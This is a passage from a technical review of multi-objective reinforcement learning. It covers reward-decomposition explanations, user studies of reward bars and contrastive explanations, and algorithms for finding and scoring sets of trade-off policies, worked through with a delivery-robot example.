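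The paper's test case is a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off. It loses 1 point per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which wastes fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi usually refuels first and drops the passenger off only after about step 23. The component value for drop-offs would show only a smaller reward, not this change of plan.

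The paper compared its forecasts with exact probabilities and concluded that they were reliable. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, but some individual forecasts were far off. For actions the policy would not choose, the largest error in the probability of a move averaged 0.78 over ten training runs. Explaining why the taxi went south and not east depends on forecasts for east, which is an action the policy did not choose.

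The forecast also covers only a limited number of steps, H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the omitted part can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, that is about 74 out of a possible 100. Towers and colleagues include the later rewards by combining them into one final entry.

### What the gaps leave open

All of these explanations rely on the agent's predictions, which may be wrong. An operator can check some of them against the rewards the agent later collects. MacGlashan and colleagues did this with the lunar lander and found that its prediction of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives that reward, and the lander's observations do not change in the meantime, so the agent had no information about how close the reward was. The predictions improved once the researchers added a measure of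 how long the lander had been still. But this check covers only the action the agent took. For example, an operator can see from the robot's logs how much comfort was lost by crossing the square, but not how much would have been lost by going round.

The gaps are also calculated as if the robot will return to its current policy after going round this square, and that policy may take it through the next crowd. The detour could therefore look barely worthwhile, even if a robot that always avoided crowds would be much more comfortable to live with.

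This matters when an operator wants to try new weights. Doubling the weight on comfort changes its gap from −5 to −10 and the total from +2 to −3, so the robot should now go round. The calculation is correct for this one turn, but it reuses values that describe the old policy, and the robot's later behaviour would change after training with the new weights.

The gaps also don't justify the weights. If the designers had given comfort half the weight and the robot's later behaviour had stayed the same, the comfort gap would be −2.5. The disadvantages would total 3.5, and arrival time alone would outweigh them. The explanation would then be shorter and perhaps more convincing, only because the designers cared less about pedestrians. An MSX proves that the choice follows from the agent's predictions and weights, but not that five points is a fair penalty for the pedestrians' discomfort.

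### Comparing whole policies

An operator who wants to know how a consistently gentler robot would behave needs to compare policies. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for this and distinguishes it from reward decomposition, which explains individual actions. In the paper's example, a robot crossing a building tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. Its planner minimises a weighted sum of the costs for these three goals.

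For each component, the planner looks for an alternative policy that does better on that component. It sets a target for the component, reduces its weight, and finds the policy with the best weighted sum among those that meet the target. The result is Pareto-optimal, which makes it a serious alternative.

We can apply this to the five delivery policies from the start. Equal weights select B, which scores 7 for speed and 6 for comfort. A target of at least 8 for speed leads to A, which gains 3 points of speed over B and loses 6 of comfort. A target of at least 7 for comfort leads to C, which gains 1 point of comfort over B and loses 4 of speed. Raising the comfort target to 9 leads to D, which gains 4 points of comfort over B and loses 7 of speed.

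The size of the target therefore determines which trade-off people see. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a small target can produce an alternative too similar to the original to be informative. They suggest a larger target that the planner can fall short of, with a penalty, as long as the component still improves. How to choose the target remains open, though they suggest it could come from a user's question.

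The system then fills in a sentence template stating what the robot could improve and by how much, which route would achieve this, what would get worse, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For example, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If no policy can improve a component, the system states that its current value is already the best possible. The system uses natural units where possible. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the system counts how many places the robot would enter at each level of intrusiveness.

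Minutes and collisions are easier to judge than weighted points, but calling a gain "not worth" the loss still only restates the weights. The method also requires a full model of how the world responds to each action. For each component, the planner solves a new optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. This is feasible for a map of a building, but the problem would quickly become too large for a robot that acts on camera images.

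Other methods let the user propose the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) simulates the agent's policy and the user's, then reports the states and outcomes that only one of them reaches. The method follows only the most likely course of events, so it can miss a rare accident. The system by Kim and colleagues accepts requests in ordinary language. If a user asks what would happen if the pumps ran more conservatively, the system makes each change to their settings smaller. The user can also ask for a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off, and a language model will write it.

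These comparisons answer the user's question, but the user may have asked about a poor alternative. If a user compares B with E, which B dominates, the choice seems to involve no trade-off. Contrasts are also not always the easiest explanations to use. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), participants often preferred complete descriptions of a policy, which were never worse than contrastive ones.

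*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) looks for the behaviours that make one policy faster and another more energy-efficient. It studies simulated robots, including a two-legged runner that can take long, fast leaps or short strides that save energy. The researchers record an agent's runs under fixed weights, cut them into pieces of 20 time steps and group similar pieces. They then train one smaller network to imitate the agent using all the pieces, and others using all but one group. If leaving out a group raises one reward component's total and lowers another's, that behaviour probably helps to set the trade-off. If every total falls, the network may just have had worse training data. The evidence about the original agent is indirect, because the comparison shows how the networks imitating it depend on their training data.

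## What people understand from component explanations

An explanation can follow correctly from an agent's component values and still be of no use to the person reading it. Several experiments have tested whether such explanations help, but they measured different abilities. After a day of watching the delivery robot with its component values on display, an operator might be able to:

1. describe how the robot makes decisions in general,
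2. predict which way it will turn at the next junction,
3. name its priorities, such as speed over comfort,
4. correct its weights if those priorities are wrong.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. An operator who knows that the robot puts speed first may still mispredict a turn, because the turn also depends on how crowded each route is. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats predicting an action and identifying a goal as separate tests. It also points out that explanations that include the next action can't be used in a prediction test. A chart of component values for every available action gives away the next action, because the agent takes the one with the highest total.

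### Describing how an agent decides

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game for the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects around it, some of which are friendly. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The reward has six components, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts.

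The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, which show the component values of each available action. A third saw saliency maps instead of bars, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both. After watching 14 decisions, participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers marked each description on four equally weighted ideas, including the idea that the agent tries to maximise its score, and gave small bonuses and deductions for other details.

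People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). The published sums of squares imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. Neither display alone produced a significant gain over the control. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen bars, with or without maps, with everyone who hadn't. Those who had seen bars scored higher (p = .012), but the bars accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores. Because some of these people also saw maps, the result doesn't establish that bars are enough by themselves. The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .086).

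The two displays also seemed to draw attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its total score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when close to death, 10 had seen maps. The researchers singled out these 2 of their 18 answer categories because the groups differed on them, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

The bars also helped some people find a fault in the agent, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". For many attacks on enemies, the agent predicted heavy losses from damage to its allies, even though after training it appeared to attack an ally only when it had no other option. It had learned with SARSA, so its values still allowed for the random moves it made during training. Only eight participants pointed out the fault, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen bars. This is good evidence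 that component values can reveal an error that is invisible in an agent's behaviour, though most people who saw the bars missed it.

The bars also took effort to read. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports that people who saw bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = .007, with a moderate effect size of 0.54). At every decision, people who saw both displays took longer than the extra time for bars plus the extra time for maps would predict. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

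### Predicting the next action

In the same experiment, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack before they saw its choice and the explanation. The bars could therefore improve a prediction only through what participants had learned from earlier decisions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that any display improved prediction overall. They argue that averaging over such different situations would cancel out the effects.

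Bars seemed to help people predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless they were the only enemies on the map, and none of its six reward components was for tanks. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. At one of these decisions, about two-thirds of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen bars. Many of those who predicted wrongly expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or threatened an ally.

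At three other decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. In one case the agent attacked the weakest enemy, which a control participant correctly guessed from its low health. Some participants with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen and rejected the simple answer. At two more decisions, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group did better there than the 25% expected from guessing, and everyone who had seen only bars got one of the two wrong.

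Explanations add little when the agent's choice is obvious. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted the choice correctly without an explanation. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations only when people ask for them.

### Naming an agent's priorities

The evidence for component explanations is stronger when people only have to identify what an agent prioritizes. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, one with a simulated car on a motorway (127 participants after screening) and one with the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man (159 after screening). Each participant saw several agents with different rewards. One car, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane.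 For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

Some participants saw reward bars next to still images of the agent, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied which moments people saw, either sampling them at random or using HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of action matters most.

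People who saw reward-decomposition bars named the agent's priorities more accurately than people who did not, both in the car experiment (p-values between .014 and .018) and in Ms. Pac-Man (p < .001). Septon and colleagues report no standardised effect sizes. HIGHLIGHTS helped people without bars in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002), but it brought no significant further gain for people with bars in either experiment.

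The moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS may still help when two priorities are close. For the car that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, people shown bars were right 44% of the time with random moments and 55% with HIGHLIGHTS. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. One Ms. Pac-Man agent only slightly preferred chasing ghosts to eating ordinary pills. Even with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, people identified that preference only 31% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

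Another weakness of the Ms. Pac-Man results is how the researchers decided which answers were correct. In the car experiment, they could read an agent's priorities from the rewards they had set. They couldn't do this in Ms. Pac-Man because the labyrinth has far more ordinary pills than ghosts. An agent with equal weights focused mainly on the pills, even though each was worth 1 point and a ghost was worth at least 20. Septon and colleagues therefore worked out the priorities by watching each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. The bars also show Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the evidence the researchers used to set the correct answers. The researchers suggest that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

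This example also shows that a priority is different from a weight. A tall bar for pills may only mean that there are many pills to eat. An operator who wanted the agent to chase more ghosts could see from the bars that pills came first, but not how far to change the weights.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a view of what the agent would have done otherwise. Their method, COViz, shows a video of the agent's path beside the path it would have taken if it had chosen its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for a few steps. They used the simulated motorway again, and asked people to compare pairs of components. In the first of two studies, each of 115 participants saw one type of display. In the second, each of 49 participants saw three. The average shares of correct answers were:

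| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Selected moments, no further explanation | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Reward bars and COViz videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, people scored higher with bars and videos together than with either alone (p < .001). Based on the first study's test statistic, a random person with both would outscore a random person with only bars about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have raised those scores, but the first study didn't have this problem.

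The evidence for bars alone is weaker. Amitai and colleagues do not report a test comparing bars with the selected moments without further explanation, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.31 is only suggestive. They describe performance with bars as better than random, but that can be true only if people had a third possible answer, such as "no preference", because guessing between two components would score 0.5 on average.

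The agents in both papers also learned with HRA, whose component values can be poor forecasts of the rewards the agent will collect. The agent still uses those values to choose actions, so they can help people identify its priorities. Neither paper tested whether the bars gave people false expectations.

A forecast without named components was much less informative. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents for four different goals and asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal. With one display, which described the total reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, people chose the right goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

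Much of that small gain came from one agent, whose goal was to lose a life as quickly as possible. It was the only agent with negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. People did better, at 53.0%, with a video of the agent in a similar situation. The experiment doesn't test reward decomposition, because each agent had only one goal. But it suggests that component names matter, because small positive rewards can look much the same whether the agent is eating dots or staying alive.

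### Noticing and correcting the wrong weights

To correct an agent's weights, people first have to notice that its trade-off differs from the one they want. Sukkerd and colleagues tested this step using their contrastive explanations of a robot's route through a building. They gave each of 99 online participants a set of prices to use as their preferences, such as $1 per second of travel. Participants then judged whether each of three routes was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned half of the routes with the same prices and the other half with different ones.

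The control group saw the robot's chosen route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of each. Because both groups saw the component totals for the chosen route, the experiment isolates the benefit of seeing alternatives.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with alternatives (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). This doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion words it that way. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model gives these chances of a correct answer:

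| Robot's priorities | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Differ from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

When they weren't shown alternatives, people whose preferences differed from the robot's did slightly worse than chance. They knew the component values of the robot's route but not whether a better route existed. This strongly supports showing people the alternatives as well as the component values of the agent's choice.

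But the assigned prices made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants could compare routes by multiplying and adding, and they had already shown in a screening test that they could calculate a route's total cost. A building manager may not know how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid one collision. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply a preference they are given, but not whether the explanation would help them form one.

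Participants also never had to say which weight was wrong, choose a new one or check how the robot behaved with it. None of the other experiments tested this either. MacGlashan and colleagues did change a weight after studying their influence plots, but they had designed the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand an agent, but that people need further explanation before they can act on them.

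### Confidence and satisfaction

An operator may misread an explanation without realising it, and so approve a robot whose priorities differ from their own. In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, seeing alternatives raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But people made more mistakes when the robot's priorities differed from theirs than when they matched, and were about as confident in both cases.

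Towers and colleagues found that people were often overconfident about an agent's goal. When the explanation was a written description of the agent's next action, more confident answers were less accurate. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to how often they were right, for all four types of explanation.

Better explanations don't necessarily feel better to users, so a company that let its operators vote on a display could reject the one that helped them most. Septon and colleagues found that bars improved accuracy over videos without increasing confidence or satisfaction. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the group with no explanation beyond the selected moments had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In their second study, 57% of participants ranked the COViz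 videos first and 53% ranked the combination last.

### Who took part

Researchers have tested whether reward bars help people describe and predict an agent only on students and other members of one university. About half of these participants studied engineering, and 78% had played at least ten hours of strategy games. The other experiments with component or trade-off explanations recruited online workers and paid them a few dollars each. No participant in any of these experiments operated a deployed agent, paid for one or had to live with its decisions.

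Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, came closer to professional use. In a study with 14 participants, they report that developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with their system, LangXRL, than with a baseline. But LangXRL explains agents in language rather than through reward components, so these results provide little evidence about reward bars.

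Researchers also chose the components in all of these studies. Septon and colleagues suggest that future work could ask users which components they find meaningful and split the reward accordingly.

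## Computing a set of policies that covers the trade-offs

In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, people judged a robot's route much better when they could also see alternatives. The delivery robot's five policies fit in a table, but a real robot has far too many to list, so an algorithm must search for the alternatives worth offering. Most algorithms search by training the agent under different weights, which limits the policies they can find.

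### Policies that weights can and cannot select

Let w be the weight on speed, which makes the weight on comfort 1 − w. Each policy's score is then a straight line in w:

- A: 10w
- B: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w
- C: 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w
- D: 10(1 − w) = 10 − 10w

E scores 5 + w, always one point less than B. D and B tie when 10 − 10w = 6 + w, at w = 4/11, and B and A tie when 6 + w = 10w, at w = 2/3. As the weight on speed rises, the best policy therefore changes twice:

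| Weight on speed | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below 4/11 (about 0.36) | D |
| from 4/11 to 2/3 | B |
| above 2/3 | A |

No value of w gives C the highest score. C comes closest at w = 4/11, where it scores 5.55 and both B and D score 6.36. On a plot of speed against comfort, C lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from D to B. At C's speed of 3, the line is at a comfort of 8.29, while C has a comfort of only 7. The city that requires a comfort of at least 7 would still need C.

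A supported policy is a Pareto-optimal policy that is best under at least one choice of weights. A, B and D are supported, and C is not. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction among a language model's possible answers, except that they require a supported answer to be best across a whole range of weights. They train the model to produce a small set of answers and reward the set for its best score, averaged over random weights. They prove that the best possible set never needs an unsupported answer, even a Pareto-optimal one. This works well for anyone whose preference is a weighted sum, but in the city's case such training gives the agent no reason to find C.

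A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights, and {A, B, D} is one. It can leave out some supported policies. If the robot had another policy earning (3.5, 8), on the line between D and B, that policy would tie with both at w = 4/11, and at every other weight one of them would be better. Someone who chooses by a weighted sum therefore loses nothing if it is left out. Hayes and colleagues point out that the full Pareto set is often infinite, especially if policies may act at random, and that a convex coverage set can be much smaller.

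They recommend choosing which set to compute based on what is already known about the users. If the delivery company is sure its weight on speed will stay between 0.4 and 0.6, it needs only B. If it might impose a minimum level of comfort, a convex coverage set is too small unless the robot is allowed to mix policies.

### Training one policy at a time

The simplest search trains a separate agent at each of several evenly spaced weights. With steps of 0.1, the robot would need eleven training runs to find three policies, and the search could still miss a policy that is best only for weights between 0.42 and 0.48.

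Optimistic linear support picks the weights one by one, using what earlier runs have found. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with deep Q-learning. The method takes in a task with separate reward components, a learner that reports component values, and a threshold for the smallest improvement worth pursuing. It returns a set of policies with their return vectors. For the robot, it would work like this:

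1. Train at the extreme weights. A weight of 1 on speed gives A, and a weight of 0 gives D.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. A and D tie at w = 0.5, with a score of 5.
3. Estimate how much a new policy could gain at each corner. The first two runs found that no policy exceeds 10 on either component, so nothing can score more than 10 at w = 0.5. The possible gain is 5.
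4. Train at the corner with the largest possible gain. This run finds B, which scores 6.5 and creates two new corners, 4/11 and 2/3.
5. Repeat until no corner offers a gain above the threshold. Since B is the best policy at equal weights, no policy's speed and comfort can add up to more than 13. This leaves possible gains of 1.09 at 4/11 and 1 at 2/3. Training there finds nothing better, and the search ends.

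The robot needs five runs, and the last two only confirm that the set is complete. Checking the corners is enough because a set of policies always has its largest shortfall at one of them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the method to operating an electricity network, again starting with the extreme weights.

If every run finds the best policy for its weights, the search ends with a convex coverage set after finitely many runs. Mossalam and colleagues acknowledge that deep Q-learning does not guarantee that a run will find the best policy. Their estimate of the possible gain assumes that all earlier runs succeeded, so they call it a heuristic.

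A single bad training run can make the search miss a policy. Suppose training at w = 0.5 stops too early and returns E, which scores 5.5. The algorithm then uses 11 as the upper limit on the sum of speed and comfort. The new corners are 5/11 and 5/9, and the estimated gains there are only 0.45 and 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the search ends without finding B, which would gain a full point at both corners.

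Each run also requires a full training session. To waste less training, Mossalam and colleagues started each network from the one trained at the nearest earlier reward weights, with its last layer reset. In a task where a submarine collects treasure, this gave more accurate results than starting from scratch. Copying the whole network was riskier because further training made its errors significantly larger if the old network was already optimal for the new reward weights.

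### Choosing the next weights by a guaranteed gain

In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) object that the optimistic estimates are often far too high, which leads to training at weights where there is little to gain. Their algorithm, GPI-LS, also trains at corner weights but ranks them by a guaranteed gain.

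The ranking uses generalised policy improvement, which combines stored policies into a new one that does at least as well as each of them for any weights. At every corner, GPI-LS compares the combined policy's score with the best stored policy's score. It trains next where the gap is largest, starting from the best stored policy. If training stops before the new policy is finished, the algorithm can return to the same weights later, so one weak result does less damage than in the example with E.

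Like optimistic linear support, GPI-LS takes a task and a learner and returns a set of policies. For a task with finitely many states and actions, Alegre and colleagues prove that it finds a convex coverage set in finitely many iterations if each completed run is optimal. If each completed run is within ε of optimal, the final set is within ε of the best score for every choice of weights.

They also limit the loss from stopping early. For an agent that follows the combined policy:

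loss ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] × (r_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + δ)

Here r_max is the largest possible length of the reward vector, and δ is the largest amount by which a trained policy falls short of the optimum for its own weights. Suppose γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0. If the new weight on speed differs by 0.1 from the nearest trained one, the two weight vectors are 0.14 apart and the loss is at most 28, on a scale where no total exceeds 100. But if δ is 0.4, the limit rises by 80 to 108, which is too high to rule anything out on that scale. The formula shows why nearby training weights help, but an operator could rarely use it to certify a robot.

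Alegre and colleagues tested GPI-LS on the submarine task with only 4,000 training steps per iteration. A competing method based on optimistic linear support ended with a worse set of policies because it stored partly trained policies and used their values to choose the next weights. GPI-LS quickly brought the largest shortfall across all weights close to zero, both in this task and in one where a cart mines two ores while saving fuel.

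In a third task, a one-legged robot trades forward speed against jumping height. GPI-LS achieved higher scores than PGMORL, which trains a population of six agents, even though PGMORL had ten times as many interactions with the simulator. Nobody knows the best possible policies for this task, so the researchers couldn't calculate the largest shortfall and could compare the methods only with each other.

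### One network for all the weights

Separate policies take up storage and share little of what they learn. A weight-conditioned policy replaces them with a single network. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trains such a network with envelope Q-learning. The network takes in the state and the weights and returns a list of component values for each action. The agent takes the action whose component values have the highest weighted sum.

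During training, the network learns from this target, in which r and Q are lists with one entry per component:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′, w′), where a′ and w′ maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

Envelope Q-learning searches over other weights w′ as well as next actions a′, whereas an ordinary update keeps the weights w fixed and searches only for the best next action. Suppose the network behaves like E when given equal weights but has already learned B while training with a weight of 0.6 on speed. B's component values score 6.5 at equal weights and E's score 5.5, so the update uses B's values as the target for equal weights too. To keep the calculation manageable, the search covers only a random sample of weights at each step.

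Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge, for every w, to component values with the best weighted sum. Each update reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. The proof assumes exact updates over all states and weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on samples will converge to these values. It also covers only weighted sums, and no amount of training will reach C.

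Yang and colleagues tested envelope Q-learning on a branching tree in which every leaf holds a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. The agent turns left or right at each fork, and every leaf is the best one for some choice of weights. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how many optimal leaves the agent found with how many of its answers were optimal. With 64 leaves, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and a similar network without the wider search scored 0.914. In a version of Super Mario with five reward components, envelope Q-learning's average score was about twice as high as the other network's (321 against 163), but the standard deviations over five runs were also large (147 and 78).

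For their submarine tests, Yang and colleagues and Mossalam and colleagues both changed the treasures' values so that every Pareto-optimal treasure would be best under some weights. Their results therefore show how well a method finds supported policies. The original task also had treasures like C, which these methods would have missed.

### Asking for a return vector

A network can also take a desired result as input. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, use this approach to avoid assumptions about the shape of the front. Their network takes the state, a desired return vector and the number of steps allowed to achieve it, and outputs a score for each action.

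Training resembles imitation. The agent records its runs and labels each step with the run's return. The network learns to predict the agent's action from the state and that return. As the network improves, the agent collects better runs and trains on those. Because the recorded actions don't change as the network learns, training is more stable than in Q-learning, where the targets depend on the network's own estimates.

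*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how to run such a network. Suppose an operator asks the robot for C's return, (3, 7), in five steps. If the first step earns 1 for speed and 2 for comfort, the robot subtracts these from the target and gives the network a new target of (2, 5) for the remaining four steps. It repeats this after every step. This method works despite the dent in the front because it doesn't use weights.

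The drawback is that operators must request a trade-off that some policy can achieve. No policy earns (10, 10), but a network given that request will still produce actions. The network also can't learn to reach a trade-off that no recorded run has come near.

Luck causes another problem. If the robot once cut through a market on an unusually empty day, that run has high totals for both speed and comfort. The network would learn to repeat those actions when someone asks for those totals, but the market is usually crowded, so the actions usually won't achieve them.

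### Measuring how good a set is

Researchers mostly use two numbers to compare these sets. Hypervolume measures the region that a set of policies covers, starting from a reference point that is no better than any of the policies on any component. With two components, it is the area of the points that are above the reference point on both and that some policy in the set matches or beats on both. If the reference point is (0, 0), B covers a rectangle of 7 × 6 = 42. C covers 3 × 7 = 21, of which 18 overlaps with B's rectangle, so it adds 3.

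Expected utility is the average score that users would get if each picked the best policy in the set for their own weights:

EU = average over w of the highest w · V(π) in the set

These are the results for four sets of robot policies, with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. The last column gives the maximum utility loss, which is Alegre and colleagues' term for the largest shortfall any user would face compared with the best available policy.

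| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42 | 272 | 6.5 | 4 |
| A, D | 0 | 300 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B, D | 42 | 342 | 7.73 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 45 | 345 | 7.73 | 0 |

A and D contribute nothing when the reference point is (0, 0), because each has a zero on one component and its rectangle has no area. If the reference point moves to (−10, −10), the pair scores higher than B, though no policy has changed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-conditioned policies, always puts the reference point at the origin because its objectives can't be negative. This makes its results easier to compare, but a policy that earns zero on one objective adds nothing to the score, however well it does on the others.

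Hypervolume can also reward variety more than quality. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) notes that a diverse set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume and a low average score. The two measures also differ in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the fruit tree task, an agent that learned from preferences matched the expected utility of an agent that knew the true rewards and exceeded its hypervolume. In a task where the agent must bring home gold and gems without being killed, its expected utility was close to optimal but its hypervolume was not as good.

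Expected utility is easier to interpret, but including C does not raise it. Because it is an average, it can also change little when some users lose a lot. Dropping B from {A, B, D} lowers expected utility by only 3%, from 7.73 to 7.5, but lowers the utility of a user with equal weights from 6.5 to 5. A company that could store only two policies and chose them by expected utility would keep A and D and drop B, the compromise.

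Researchers also calculate it in two ways. Alegre and colleagues use the value of the best policy in the set for each user's weights. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) and *BEAVER* (2025), a set of test environments, use what the network earns when it is given those weights. The second version is stricter. Suppose B is better for a user with equal weights, but the network responds to those weights with A and produces B only when the weight on speed is 0.7. The first version would give the network full credit for B, even though the user would get A.

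### When one network stops covering the weights

The study by Bonin and colleagues is the most extensive recent test of how well weight-conditioned networks keep their range. They asked whether a popular way of reusing data helps. They trained four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking and swimming robots, for 150,000 steps per run, with at least 16 runs for each of the 36 combinations in the main comparisons.

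Such networks learn from stored experience, and each stored step includes the weights the agent was using. Relabelling replaces those weights with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. The idea comes from training agents to reach places, where a robot that aimed for the kitchen but ended up in the hall has still given a good example of how to reach the hall. The same reasoning does not apply to trade-offs. If a hopping robot is supposed to balance speed against energy and falls over almost at once, its few steps have some ratio of speed to energy, but they are not a good example of how to achieve that ratio.

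Relabelling made performance worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in only one. The worst drop was about four standard deviations. In the harmed combinations, the networks fell below 90% of the ordinary network's score on an average of 69% of all possible weights. Most of the networks that the researchers examined in detail still did well near the trade-offs they had happened to achieve but badly elsewhere, so an operator who tried only weights near those trade-offs would not have noticed the problem.

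The damage appeared only when relabelling was almost total. In one hopping task, relabelling half of the stored steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them was disastrous. Bonin and colleagues therefore blended the weights, using 25% of the achieved trade-off and 75% of the requested one. This restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the share of abandoned weights from 69% to 6%. Envelope Q-learning also reuses stored steps under new weights, but it draws those weights at random, so these results aren't evidence against it.

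The study also found a simpler fault in the usual relabelling formula, which turns negative totals into a weight of zero. In the four tasks that include a penalty for energy or effort, between 86% and 100% of the new weights were useless because they could never put any weight on the penalty, so the networks were learning to ignore it. Bonin and colleagues corrected this before running the main comparison, so it doesn't explain the 19 failures.

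Even the ordinary networks offered fewer distinct trade-offs than one might expect. Bonin and colleagues calculated an effective number for each network, in which a trade-off counts for less if it wins only a small share of the weights. The average was 2.6 without relabelling and 1.9 with it. But a higher count isn't always better. In the hopping task where its algorithm had its worst result, the relabelled network kept its variety of trade-offs but fell below the 90% mark for every choice of weights.

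### Extreme weights, gaps and more objectives

Extreme weights also cause problems. When the weight on comfort is exactly zero, a robot that earns 10 for speed and a very low score for comfort does as well as A, so training at that weight may return a dominated policy. A tiny positive weight breaks the tie in theory, but the difference in score may be too small for a network to learn. Some algorithms also train little at the extremes. CAPQL, one of those that Bonin and colleagues tested, draws its training weights from a cone around equal weights. Optimistic linear support instead trains at the extremes first.

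A gap in the computed front is hard to interpret because the return vectors alone don't show whether it contains a Pareto-optimal policy. The set {A, B, D} has two gaps. C lies in the gap between D and B, although no weights select it, while the robot has no Pareto-optimal policy between B and A. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes an algorithm that looks for the largest gaps and fine-tunes the policies around them. This is a sensible use of extra training, but failing to find a policy in a gap doesn't prove that none exists there.

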